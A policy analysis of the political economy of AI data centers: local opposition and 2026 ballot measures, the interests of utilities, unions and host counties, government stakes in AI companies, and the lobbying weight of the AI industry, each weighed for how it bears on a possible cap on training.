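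### Political action by energy companies, unions and landowners

Energy companies have been politically active, but often against each other. In 2024 Talen, which owns a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, wanted to send more of its power directly to an Amazon data center next door. Two utilities, AEP and Exelon, objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs. Federal regulators rejected the arrangement. Both sides wanted the data center's business but disagreed about who should profit from it.

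Gui and Dai note that people disagree about whether AI will speed up investment in renewable power or keep fossil plants open, so each kind of energy company can claim that AI needs its product. Gas companies want approval for new plants. Brettell and Berkowitz describe lawsuits and protests over the utility Entergy's plan to power a Meta data center in Louisiana. The state's governor and utility regulators supported the plan. In 2025, solar and wind trade associations argued that Congress should keep their industries' tax credits because data centers needed the electricity, but Congress cut the credits short.

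Turbine makers such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy have several years of orders. They seem to have played a smaller public role in the fights over data centers, perhaps because demand for turbines exceeds supply.

Some landowners campaign for data centers before they sell their land. In 2021, owners of rural land in Prince William County, Virginia, asked the county to open about 2,100 acres to data centers. The county's supervisors agreed in 2023, but a judge voided the decision in 2025 because the county had not given the public proper notice. An owner still waiting for approval could lose a large sum if it is denied.

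Construction unions have done the most to defend the buildout. In September 2026, electricians' and plumbers' unions formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight construction moratoriums (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). The group, the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026), calls itself the first nationwide coalition of labor and business on data centers. A separate agreement between OpenAI and NABTU, the federation of building trades unions, covers policy and project approvals as well as apprenticeships.

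Building trades unions have an interest in the buildout because it creates jobs. One Michigan project promised 2,500 construction jobs, according to NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*. An Associated Press report published by Fortune (2026) describes the unions helping to counter local opposition and hostile bills in Congress and the states. The unions also repeat the companies' argument about competition with China. When New York paused large data centers, the president of Long Island's building trades council opposed the decision in a newspaper essay (Aracich, 2026, *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums*).

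The building trades could win support on the left for AI companies, as industrial unions did for fossil fuels, but other unions disagree with them. Bomey reports that the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, wants to restrict AI that monitors workers or makes health care decisions without human oversight, while the Teamsters want a human safety operator in every driverless truck. These rules cover how people use AI, though, so a union could support all of them and have no opinion on training AI models.

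### What host regions gain

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, D.C., has the world's largest concentration of data centers. They provide almost half of its property tax revenue, and the county estimates that it collects about $26 from them for every dollar it spends on services for them. It has used the money to pay for schools and lower the tax rate on homes.

Much of this revenue comes from a tax on the computers, which lose value quickly. Suppose a county taxes equipment at 4% a year and values a computer at 50% of its purchase price in the first year, 40% in the second and so on down to 10% in the fifth, which is close to Loudoun's method. A company that installs $1 billion of computers would pay $20 million in the first year and $4 million in the fifth. To maintain its revenue, the county therefore needs its data centers to keep buying new computers, but it collects the same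 tax whether those computers train models or store photographs.

Even Loudoun County, which depends on its data centers, has become less welcoming to new ones. In March 2025 its board of supervisors ended a rule that had let developers build data centers in some areas without the board's approval.

State governments often get a worse deal because many exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's audit commission. Kneese and Woluchem (2025), in *Data Centers Aren't the Future of American Prosperity*, report that such tax breaks cost at least ten states more than $100 million each. Customers in West Virginia will pay over $440 million for power lines that serve data centers in Virginia, according to the same paper, while Loudoun gets the tax revenue.

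State legislators have become less willing to offer incentives for data centers. Bernard (2026) found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that about 32% of data center bills from the few years before mid-2025 offered or increased incentives, compared with only 11% in the 2026 legislative sessions. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, and the two periods differ in length, but the change is too large to dismiss.

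Data centers create few permanent jobs. Kneese and Woluchem say that a finished data center typically employs fewer than 100 people, many of whom come from elsewhere. They cite a report that Amazon's planned $20 billion investment in Pennsylvania would create at least 1,250 jobs, or at most $16 million per job. Hyundai planned 8,500 jobs at its $7.6 billion car plant in Georgia, or about $900,000 per job. Data centers therefore lack the thousands of local voters who have a reason to defend a car plant, and their local defenders are mostly officials and taxpayers.

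Some regions abroad depend on technology companies for more than their data centers. In Ireland, data centers use 22% of the country's electricity. The grid operator had in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin, but the government lifted that restriction in 2026, according to Brodie, in *AI backlash is growing — and tech execs know it*. Brodie, an academic critical of the industry, thinks the government acted partly because of lobbying and partly because it fears losing the foreign investment on which Ireland built its economy. If so, to keep the good will of a company that pays a lot of tax, Irish officials might defend a data center that brings in little money.

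### The opposition

On November 3, 2026, US voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states, by CNBC's count, as reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives the details:

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
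| Approved partial bans, such as bans on large sites | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Rejected zoning changes or negotiating terms that would have helped data centers | 6 |
| Rejected a review requirement that could have slowed data centers | 1 |

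The last of these was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people where a $3 billion data center was already under construction. That fits the idea that a project creates its own defenders, but one small town is weak evidence.

The industry had tried to prevent this result. In August, Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that Build American AI, a group with about $50 million in cash, would begin an advertising campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Every local measure in those three states went against data centers.

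Measures are most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry about a project, so these places were not a random sample. But the opposition extends beyond them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

Candidates also campaigned on the issue. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which is projected to cost about $3.3 billion (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night,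 so these candidates might have won without mentioning data centers.

States have mostly been more cautious than towns about limiting data centers. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one particular project, though she agreed that a moratorium was appropriate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mills vetoes Maine data center ban* (2026).

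In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on large data center permitting. The state's environmental agency can't issue discretionary permits to data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more until officials finish a study that should take about a year. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order doesn't affect local permits or projects that had already completed their applications, and that it exempts data centers used mainly for purposes such as medical care and certain research. A stricter bill, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, was still on its way to Hochul's desk in early December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

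Axios reports that Pennsylvania and Texas have also introduced rules that could reduce construction. A 2025 Texas law requires large new power users to disclose whether they have requested the same connection elsewhere, and lets the grid operator cut off their power in an emergency. Investors told Axios that much of the opposition would fade after the midterm elections. Opposition continued a month later, when Washington's governor backed tighter rules for data centers (Sundberg 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

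### Whether local bans slow AI or only move it

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and kept the pause until 2022. Many developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, instead.

The same could happen within the United States. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that counted 28 local restrictions by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. Even if each restriction came from a different place, they would cover less than 2% of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships. They probably cover a larger share of suitable sites, since people mostly pass restrictions where developers want to build. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) reported that hyperscalers were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects in late October.

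Frontier training is especially hard to stop with local bans because a company needs only one suitable site. A site that could complete a 10^26-operation training run in a month would use about 130 megawatts, including cooling. Many of the new bans would block a site of that size, but Anthropic's campus in Indiana already has about five times that computing power.

Local opposition could still slow AI by delaying projects. If computing capacity doubles every year, a three-month delay to every project would leave companies with about 16% less capacity at any given time. They would have to choose between research and paying customers, and might well protect research.

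Some data center restrictions could make later limits harder to enforce. Several Ohio towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which gives developers a reason to build many small sites. Inspectors would find it harder to monitor training that is spread over such sites or done in countries that had not joined an agreement.

A national moratorium, which Lansing thinks the next Congress will very likely debate, would leave companies fewer places to build. They could still replace old chips with better ones in existing buildings and build abroad.

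It's also unclear how many opponents of data centers want to limit AI itself. Trapnell lists voters' worries about water, electricity, land and noise. A company could address most of these by paying for its own power supply and building farther from houses. New York's order directs a state agency to help local governments negotiate benefits from developers, such as money for child care. If the companies paid enough, the opposition might end without any effect on training. But Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also mentions concern about how fast AI infrastructure is expanding, and voters with that concern might support a cap.

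### Which of these groups a training cap would hurt

A cap would leave existing models running, so each group's loss would depend on whether it earns money from existing data centers or new ones.

Suppose data centers use 100 gigawatts and builders add 50 more each year. If a cap reduced demand so that builders added only 25 a year, no existing site would close, and utilities would still sell more power each year. But construction workers would lose half their data center work.

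| Group | Main source of income | Likely effect of a training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated utilities | Existing plants and lines, and additions to them | Little loss at first, then slower growth |
| Owners of existing power plants | High prices when power is scarce | Lower prices if forecasts of demand fall |
| Turbine makers and developers of new plants | New orders | Fewer orders, once they have worked through the current ones |
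| Construction unions | New buildings | Less work if companies build fewer sites |
| Landowners | Selling sites | Lower offers, but no effect on land already sold |
| Counties such as Loudoun | Taxes on computers | Less revenue if companies replace chips less often |
| Remote areas with one large training campus | Taxes and jobs from that campus | Large loss if the campus can't find other work |

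Remote areas with a training campus are the most exposed to a cap, but few people live there. The building trades unions have more members and better political connections, but they would lose only if a cap reduced construction. If companies responded by building more capacity to serve customers, the unions would have no financial reason to oppose the cap.

Unions might still oppose a cap. Union leaders allied with OpenAI will probably hear first from OpenAI about how a cap would affect construction, and OpenAI has reason to predict the worst. To keep the unions neutral, supporters of a cap would need to convince them that building would continue, which would be harder to do alongside people who want to stop data centers altogether.

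## Governments as investors in AI and as its regulators

National governments decide whether to impose limits on AI, while unions and counties can only lobby against them. Several governments now own shares in AI companies or earn money from those companies' sales, so the officials who decide on a limit may also have to explain any resulting financial loss to their own treasury.

### How governments come to have money at stake

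*The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, describes the Trump administration as reducing the risk of building data centers, helping companies sell American AI abroad and buying shares in their suppliers. In it, Chen argues that it is wrong to describe the administration's AI policy as mere deregulation. Other governments use many of the same methods.

| Form of stake | Example | What a training cap could cost the government |
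|---|---|---|
| Shares | The US government owns about 10% of the chip maker Intel | A lower share price |
| Sovereign wealth funds | Abu Dhabi's MGX owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic | Lower share prices |
| Loans and guarantees | A July 2025 US order offers both to data center developers | Unpaid debt, if a borrower fails |
| Tax breaks | US companies can deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it | Tax it expected to collect later |
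| Federal land | The US Energy Department chose four sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee | Rent, if developers leave |
| Purchase contracts | The July 2025 order also offers agreements to buy a project's output | Payments for output it may no longer need |
| Shares of chip exports | Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China | The payments, if an agreement restricts exports |
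| Growth | Data centers and computing equipment drove almost all US growth in early 2025 | A weaker economy before an election |

The tax break gives the US government a larger stake than it appears to. If a profitable company buys $1 billion of chips and deducts the whole cost at once, it saves $210 million in federal tax that year, at the 21% corporate rate. It then pays 21% tax on whatever the chips earn. The government has in effect paid for about a fifth of the chips and will collect about a fifth of the returns, though it owns no shares.

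The payments on chip exports create a more direct conflict. Trump later announced that the US government would take 25% of sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, so $10 billion of sales would earn it $2.5 billion. An international cap would require governments to track chips and sometimes withhold them, and the US government would earn nothing from the chips it withheld.

Politicians probably notice the effect on economic growth most. Chen cites a calculation by the economist Jason Furman that the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without this investment. That figure overstates how much a cap would slow growth, because some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other projects, and a cap would not stop all construction.

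### The argument against public subsidy

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that governments should not spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry. They modeled a 100-megawatt US data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life and estimated what various setbacks would cost its owner.

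| Change | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Loss of the immediate federal write-off | $61 million |

The federal write-off is worth only 0.6% of the data center's value, so most companies would presumably build without it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments instead offer faster approval in return for clean energy, investment in the grid or tax commitments. They call their results tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private.

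The paper aims to keep AI infrastructure in democracies, and its advice would still lead to more data centers. But a government that has only sped up a permit has no loan or shares to protect when it later considers a limit. It could also make monitoring equipment a condition of the permit, when the developer is in a hurry and most likely to agree.

Like Marciniak, Chen worries that the public bears the industry's risks without its rewards, and adds that subsidies encourage more investments "that must find their returns" even as public concern grows. If the government owned shares in AI companies, the public would get some of the rewards, but the government would also have a reason to want the companies' value to rise.

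### Intel and the proposed stake in OpenAI

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 each. It used money Congress had already provided for grants to chip makers. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), so the stake was worth more than $40 billion. Chip shares in general had also risen.

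The Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that the US government is now Intel's largest shareholder and counts about 30 such deals with companies in various industries. Nine are with quantum computer developers, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake in his company to the administration in early 2025. In the version reported in July 2026, every leading US AI developer would put 5% of its shares into a public fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman discussed the idea with Trump and two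 cabinet secretaries. Google, Meta and Anthropic gave no sign that they would join, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger stake. His bill would take 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies, creating a fund that his office valued at $7 trillion. The money would go to dividends, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership but not at that level. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that Sanders chose 50% to give the public power over decisions. Altman's 5% would give the public a share of the profits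 but very little control.

The timing of the 5% offer made some people suspicious, because six days before it was reported, OpenAI had delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in decisions about whether to restrict OpenAI's models, and one investor called the offer a "political move" to win favor. But Altman had wanted a government stake for more than a year, so the delay cannot have been his original reason for offering one.

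The July talks were preliminary, and a deal would probably have needed an act of Congress. On October 20, ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reported that leading AI companies had only begun to sketch plans for sharing their wealth. The clearest result so far is a private gift. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Elon Musk will give two SpaceX shares to every active Trump Account, a savings account for children. The government gets no stake, but many parents will have a small reason to care about an AI company's share price.

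How strongly voters would defend a public fund depends on its size. Divided among 340 million Americans, 5% stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $270 per person in total at the companies' early July valuations, while Sanders's fund would be worth about $20,600 per person. Sanders's office expected that fund to pay everyone $1,000 a year. At the same rate, the 5% stakes would pay about $13. Many people might fight a training cap to protect $1,000 a year, but few would do so for $13.

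Alaskans defend the dividend they receive from their state's fund. After Governor Bill Walker cut it in 2016, his popularity fell, and his successor won in 2018 by promising larger payments. But the fund owns shares, bonds and property around the world, so its dividends don't depend directly on the value of oil companies. A public AI fund could likewise sell its AI shares over time and buy other assets, which would leave recipients with much less reason to oppose a cap.

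### Stakes outside the United States

**The Gulf.** MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. In October 2025 a group that included MGX, BlackRock and Nvidia agreed to pay about $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers, which operates mainly in the United States. G42, the United Arab Emirates' national AI company, is building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi for Stargate. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns a similar company, Humain, which invested $3 billion in xAI. A cap on frontier AI could therefore reduce the value of what these governments own abroad and are building at home.

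China's government has created three national chip funds since 2014, totaling about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion). A 60 billion yuan fund for AI followed in 2025. The chip funds have invested in SMIC, the country's leading maker of advanced chips. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Much of this spending is meant to free China from foreign suppliers. A cap on frontier AI that let Chinese companies keep making chips for other uses would preserve some of the investment's value, but a limit on chip production would not.

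The European Union has less to lose from limits on frontier AI because it has built less AI infrastructure. It had under 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, against about 75% for the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", large computing centers with public support, and received 76 expressions of interest. A year later nobody had started construction.

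France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns a small stake in Mistral, the leading European developer of AI models. In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral had lobbied against binding rules with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. The final law kept binding rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

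Bpifrance's shares in Mistral were worth too little to explain the French position. The government wanted a French company that could compete with American ones, and it would probably have defended Mistral even if it had owned no shares.

### What ownership would change

A 5% stake would add little to what the US government already stands to lose. The government collects 21% of a company's profits through corporate tax. Altman's plan would also give it 5% of the remaining 79%, or about 4% of profits, raising its total interest to about 25%. Sanders's plan would raise the total to about 60%.

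Anyone can see the price of shares every day. If a proposed cap reduced the value of a $42.6 billion stake by an eighth, newspapers could report a public loss of $5.3 billion that afternoon. A loss of future taxes would be harder to observe. The $5.3 billion is only about 0.1% of the federal government's yearly revenue, but losing it could still be embarrassing.

Ownership could also help a government regulate. A shareholder with a seat on the board can learn about a company's plans before the public does and object to a training run that it considers dangerous. Whether it gets this access depends on the terms of the deal much more than on the number of shares:

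- The United States bought almost 10% of Intel but received no board seat and no special right to information. It also promised to vote with the board on most matters.
- A Chinese state entity bought only 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and got one of its three board seats.
- The US government's single "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions.

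A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over large training runs and no right to profits. The government would gain control without a financial reason to favor growth. (Closing a steel plant and starting a training run are opposite kinds of decision, of course. The steel veto exists to keep production going.)

Some supporters of public ownership think governments would be more patient than private investors. A fund that owned a little of every company in the economy would lose money if an AI accident damaged its other holdings, so it might prefer slower progress. A fund that owned only AI companies would not have this incentive. Ministers also may not be more patient than pension funds, because they need to win the next election.

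The government could also design a limit so that it recovers its own investment losses. Suppose a cap cut the value of a government fund's $91 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic shares by an eighth, or about $11 billion. If the government sold permits for the training that the cap still allowed and put $2.3 billion a year from the sales into the fund, it would make up the loss in five years. The treasury would then have less reason to resist the cap, but private shareholders would have more, because their companies would pay for the permits.

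### Evidence from tobacco, telephones and oil

China's tobacco industry is an extreme case of a state owning what it regulates. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which regulates cigarettes, and the China National Tobacco Corporation, which makes nearly all of them, are in practice one organization with two names. In 2024 the industry paid the state about 1.54 trillion yuan ($215 billion), equal to about 7% of the national budget's revenue.

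China's state tobacco monopoly helped represent the country in negotiations for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty and then helped to implement it. Chinese packs still carry written warnings without pictures, and the country has no national ban on smoking in indoor public places. When the government raised the cigarette tax in 2009, the monopoly absorbed the increase, so shop prices stayed the same and smokers had no new reason to quit. In 2015 it passed a further tax increase on to smokers. Prices rose by about 10% and sales fell by about 3%. This was the most effective of these limits, and it also raised revenue for the government, which owns the monopoly.

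Other governments that own cigarette makers have differed in how they regulate tobacco. Thailand's state company once had a monopoly, yet Thailand banned tobacco advertising in 1992 and became the first Asian country to require plain packaging in 2019. Its health ministry pushed for these rules, while the company answers to the finance ministry. Japan's finance ministry owns a third of Japan Tobacco and also regulates the industry, under a law that requires it to promote the industry's healthy development. Japan's warnings, like China's, have no pictures. Its government received about 130 billion yen in dividends for 2024, compared with about 2 trillion yen a year in tobacco taxes. Australia also collects large sums from tobacco taxes but has some of the world's strictest rules, so revenue alone doesn't explain weak regulation. Making the owner the regulator seems to weaken regulation more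 than revenue does.

Two statistical studies suggest that regulators favor organizations the government owns. Edwards and Waverman (2006) examined the fees that former telephone monopolies in 15 EU countries charged competitors for connecting calls. The fees were higher where the state still owned more of the company, which suggests that regulators protected the state's investment. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. These public facilities had no private owners, so regulators can also go easy on an organization because it is part of the government, not only because the state has invested in it.

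Oil-producing states show which kinds of limits a government will accept on a company it owns. Norway owns 67% of its main oil company, Equinor, and has taxed carbon emissions from offshore production since 1991, but it still issues new drilling licenses. The tax makes each barrel cleaner to produce, while a production cap would reduce how much oil the state can sell. A government that owns shares in an AI company might similarly welcome safety tests but refuse a cap on training.

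The Natural Resource Governance Institute estimated in 2021 that state oil companies could spend more than $400 billion over ten years on projects that would break even only if the world missed its climate targets. But Denmark, which holds a 20% stake in most of its oil and gas licenses through a state company, stopped offering new licenses in 2020 and plans to end production by 2050. Its fields were already in decline, so it was giving up much less than Norway or Saudi Arabia would by doing the same.

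This evidence suggests that the US Commerce Department has a troubling combination of roles, because it holds the Intel shares, enforces export controls on chips and houses the government's center for testing AI models. It has still restricted the industry. In June 2026 it put export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, which made them unavailable worldwide for most of the month, but it owned no part of Anthropic at the time. If the department ever takes a stake in a model developer, comparing how it treats that company with how it treats the others would be the best available test of whether ownership affects its regulation.

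### Unequal stakes between countries

Suppose a worldwide training cap cost the owners of AI computing $100 billion a year, divided among countries by their share of that computing. On Carnegie's figures for 2025, the United States would lose about $75 billion, or 0.24% of its economic output, and the European Union would lose less than $5 billion, or about 0.025%. Because the cap would cost Europe about a tenth as much relative to economic output, European governments' support would be easy to win but not very useful in persuading the US government.

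Small countries with large projects could have the most to lose. If Carnegie's figure of $10 billion for 100 megawatts holds at a larger scale, the one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi will be worth about $100 billion, almost a fifth of the UAE's yearly output. A training cap would destroy only part of that value. Taiwan is exposed through TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The government owns about 6% of the company, and its exports support much of the economy.

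A cap based on each country's existing computing capacity would also preserve the American lead, and countries that have barely started to build would object. They might ask for a larger allowance to catch up, as developing countries have done in climate talks. If they got it, the United States would be restraining its own companies while subsidized rivals grew.

When a government has publicly identified itself with a company, a dispute over that company can quickly become a dispute between states. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. China detained two Canadians within days and held them until she went home almost three years later. The Chinese government treated the case as its own even though Huawei says its employees own the company. Inspectors seeking to examine Huawei's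 AI chips under an international agreement could expect a similar reaction, as could Chinese inspectors at a laboratory partly owned by the US government.

State-owned companies can also bring legal claims against another country's policy. Sweden's state-owned power company, Vattenfall, took Germany to international arbitration over its decision to close nuclear plants, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay Vattenfall about €1.4 billion. The United Arab Emirates has no investment treaty with the United States, so MGX could not bring the same kind of case over its American data centers, but the Emirati government could still raise the matter in talks about oil or military bases.

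Governments do sometimes harm their own leading companies. In 2020 and 2021, China's leaders restricted the country's largest internet companies so severely that investors lost more than $1 trillion. The leaders made this decision on their own because they wanted more control over those companies. They would probably have resisted the same restrictions if Washington had demanded them.

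## The AI industry's political weight compared with oil, finance and defense

AI companies can put pressure on a government even if it owns no part of AI. They can lobby its officials, pay for election campaigns, or be so important to the economy that politicians are afraid to hurt them. AI developers spend far less on lobbying than the oil, finance and defense industries do, but AI donors gave about as much for the 2026 US midterm elections as the oil industry did.

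### What each measure misses

US law requires companies and lobbying firms to report every quarter what they spend on or earn from federal lobbying, and the nonprofit OpenSecrets adds up the amounts by industry. The reports leave out a lot of related work. For example, the firm Forbes Tate Partners advises an AI defense company on its message but isn't registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Some money appears in the reports twice because a company and the lobbying firm it hires both report it, according to Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*.

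Super PACs must report their donors and spending, but some nonprofits can spend on elections without naming theirs. Federal records also miss most spending on state elections. Claypool (2026) notes in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* that Meta was putting $65 million into groups that oppose state lawmakers who support AI regulation.

Another measure is how many former officials an industry hires. Hughes (2025), in *Energy Sector Has Spent Hundreds of Millions of Dollars on Lobbying*, reports that about 2,200 lobbyists worked for the energy sector in the first half of 2025 and that nearly half of them had worked for the government. Their connections are valuable, since Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue once that senator left office. But many former officials never register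 as lobbyists. Hartung and Semler, in *Profits of War*, describe Pentagon officials who join venture capital firms that invest in military technology.

Jobs give an industry political weight because workers vote, but a national total doesn't show how many of those workers live in places that depend on the industry, as mining towns depend on mines. An industry's share of the stock market shows how much savers would lose if its stocks fell, but not whether they would blame the government.

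**Structural power** is the hardest kind of influence to measure. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position because companies decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. A government can't order companies to invest, but voters punish it when the economy does badly, so officials try to keep businesses confident without being asked. In April 2025, for instance, share and bond prices fell sharply after President Trump announced new tariffs, and he suspended most of them a week after the announcement. An official who drops a proposal for fear of the markets may never have met a lobbyist, so this kind of power leaves no record.

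Structural power also depends on how much a company relies on the country. A 2014 study by Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the American and British bank rescues of 2008. The US government made even healthy banks accept public money, on terms that later earned taxpayers a profit, because those banks depended on the American market and could not risk offending its regulators. HSBC could refuse the British government's help because it earned most of its money outside Britain. The leading AI companies are more like the American banks, since they rely on American customers, investors and data centers. The US government would have trouble ignoring a fall in their investment, but the companies would also have trouble leaving.

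### How AI compares with the older industries

The table uses 2024 figures. The lobbying totals come from OpenSecrets or the federal filings it uses, and the figures for jobs and market shares are approximate.

| Industry | Federal lobbying | Jobs | Share of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, counting only OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | About $3 million | About 40,000 worldwide | 7%, all of it Nvidia |
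| AI, also counting Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft | About $70 million | About 2.1 million worldwide, mostly at Amazon | 24% |
| Oil and gas | Over $150 million | About 500,000 in the US, without gas stations | 3% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | Over $600 million | About 9 million in the US | 16% |
| Defense | About $150 million | About 1 million in the US | 2% |

Finance looks so large partly because OpenSecrets includes insurers and property companies. An OpenSecrets researcher said in Bloomberg Government's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025) that securities firms alone spend roughly as much as oil and gas companies. Electric utilities had reached about the same level, though much of their lobbying has nothing to do with data centers.

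In 2024, the AI industry spent either 2% as much on lobbying as the oil industry or nearly half as much, depending on whether one includes Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Leaving them out would be misleading because they own much of the infrastructure that a limit on AI would affect, but they would lobby heavily even if AI didn't exist. Meta faces proposed laws on children's online safety, for example, and Amazon has an interest in delivery and labor rules. The companies' lobbying reports list these subjects but not the amount spent on each.

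Bloomberg Government tried to isolate lobbying on AI by searching lobbying reports for related words. It found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure counts all the income from any report that mentions AI, even if the report also lists other subjects. It leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbyists, and it includes money from opponents of the AI industry, such as record companies.

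AI companies' spending on lobbying is growing quickly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. At that rate they would spend $30 million a year, about a fifth of what the oil and gas industry spent in 2024. POGO's figure may be too high. It implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the amounts listed for them in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted some payments to outside firms twice.

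Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Stan's figures for the second quarter show that the seven largest technology companies, including Nvidia, spent $21.25 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent another $3.17 million. At that rate, the nine companies would spend almost $100 million a year, about two-thirds of the oil and gas total.

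The companies with the most invested in buildings and chips have not increased their lobbying much. Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, roughly as much as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Over the same period, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Google and Microsoft's capital expenditure was rising fast, so they should have raised their lobbying too if sunk investment were the main reason for it. But they already had large teams in Washington (Google's parent, Alphabet, had 88 lobbyists in early 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026)), a friendly administration, and no serious proposal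 for a training cap to fight.

The AI industry has already roughly caught up with the oil and gas industry in election donations. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies and a few of their executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms. *The money behind the ads* (Follow the Oil and Gas Money Project, 2026) reports $179 million in donations from the oil and gas industry. The two groups used different methods, so the comparison is approximate.

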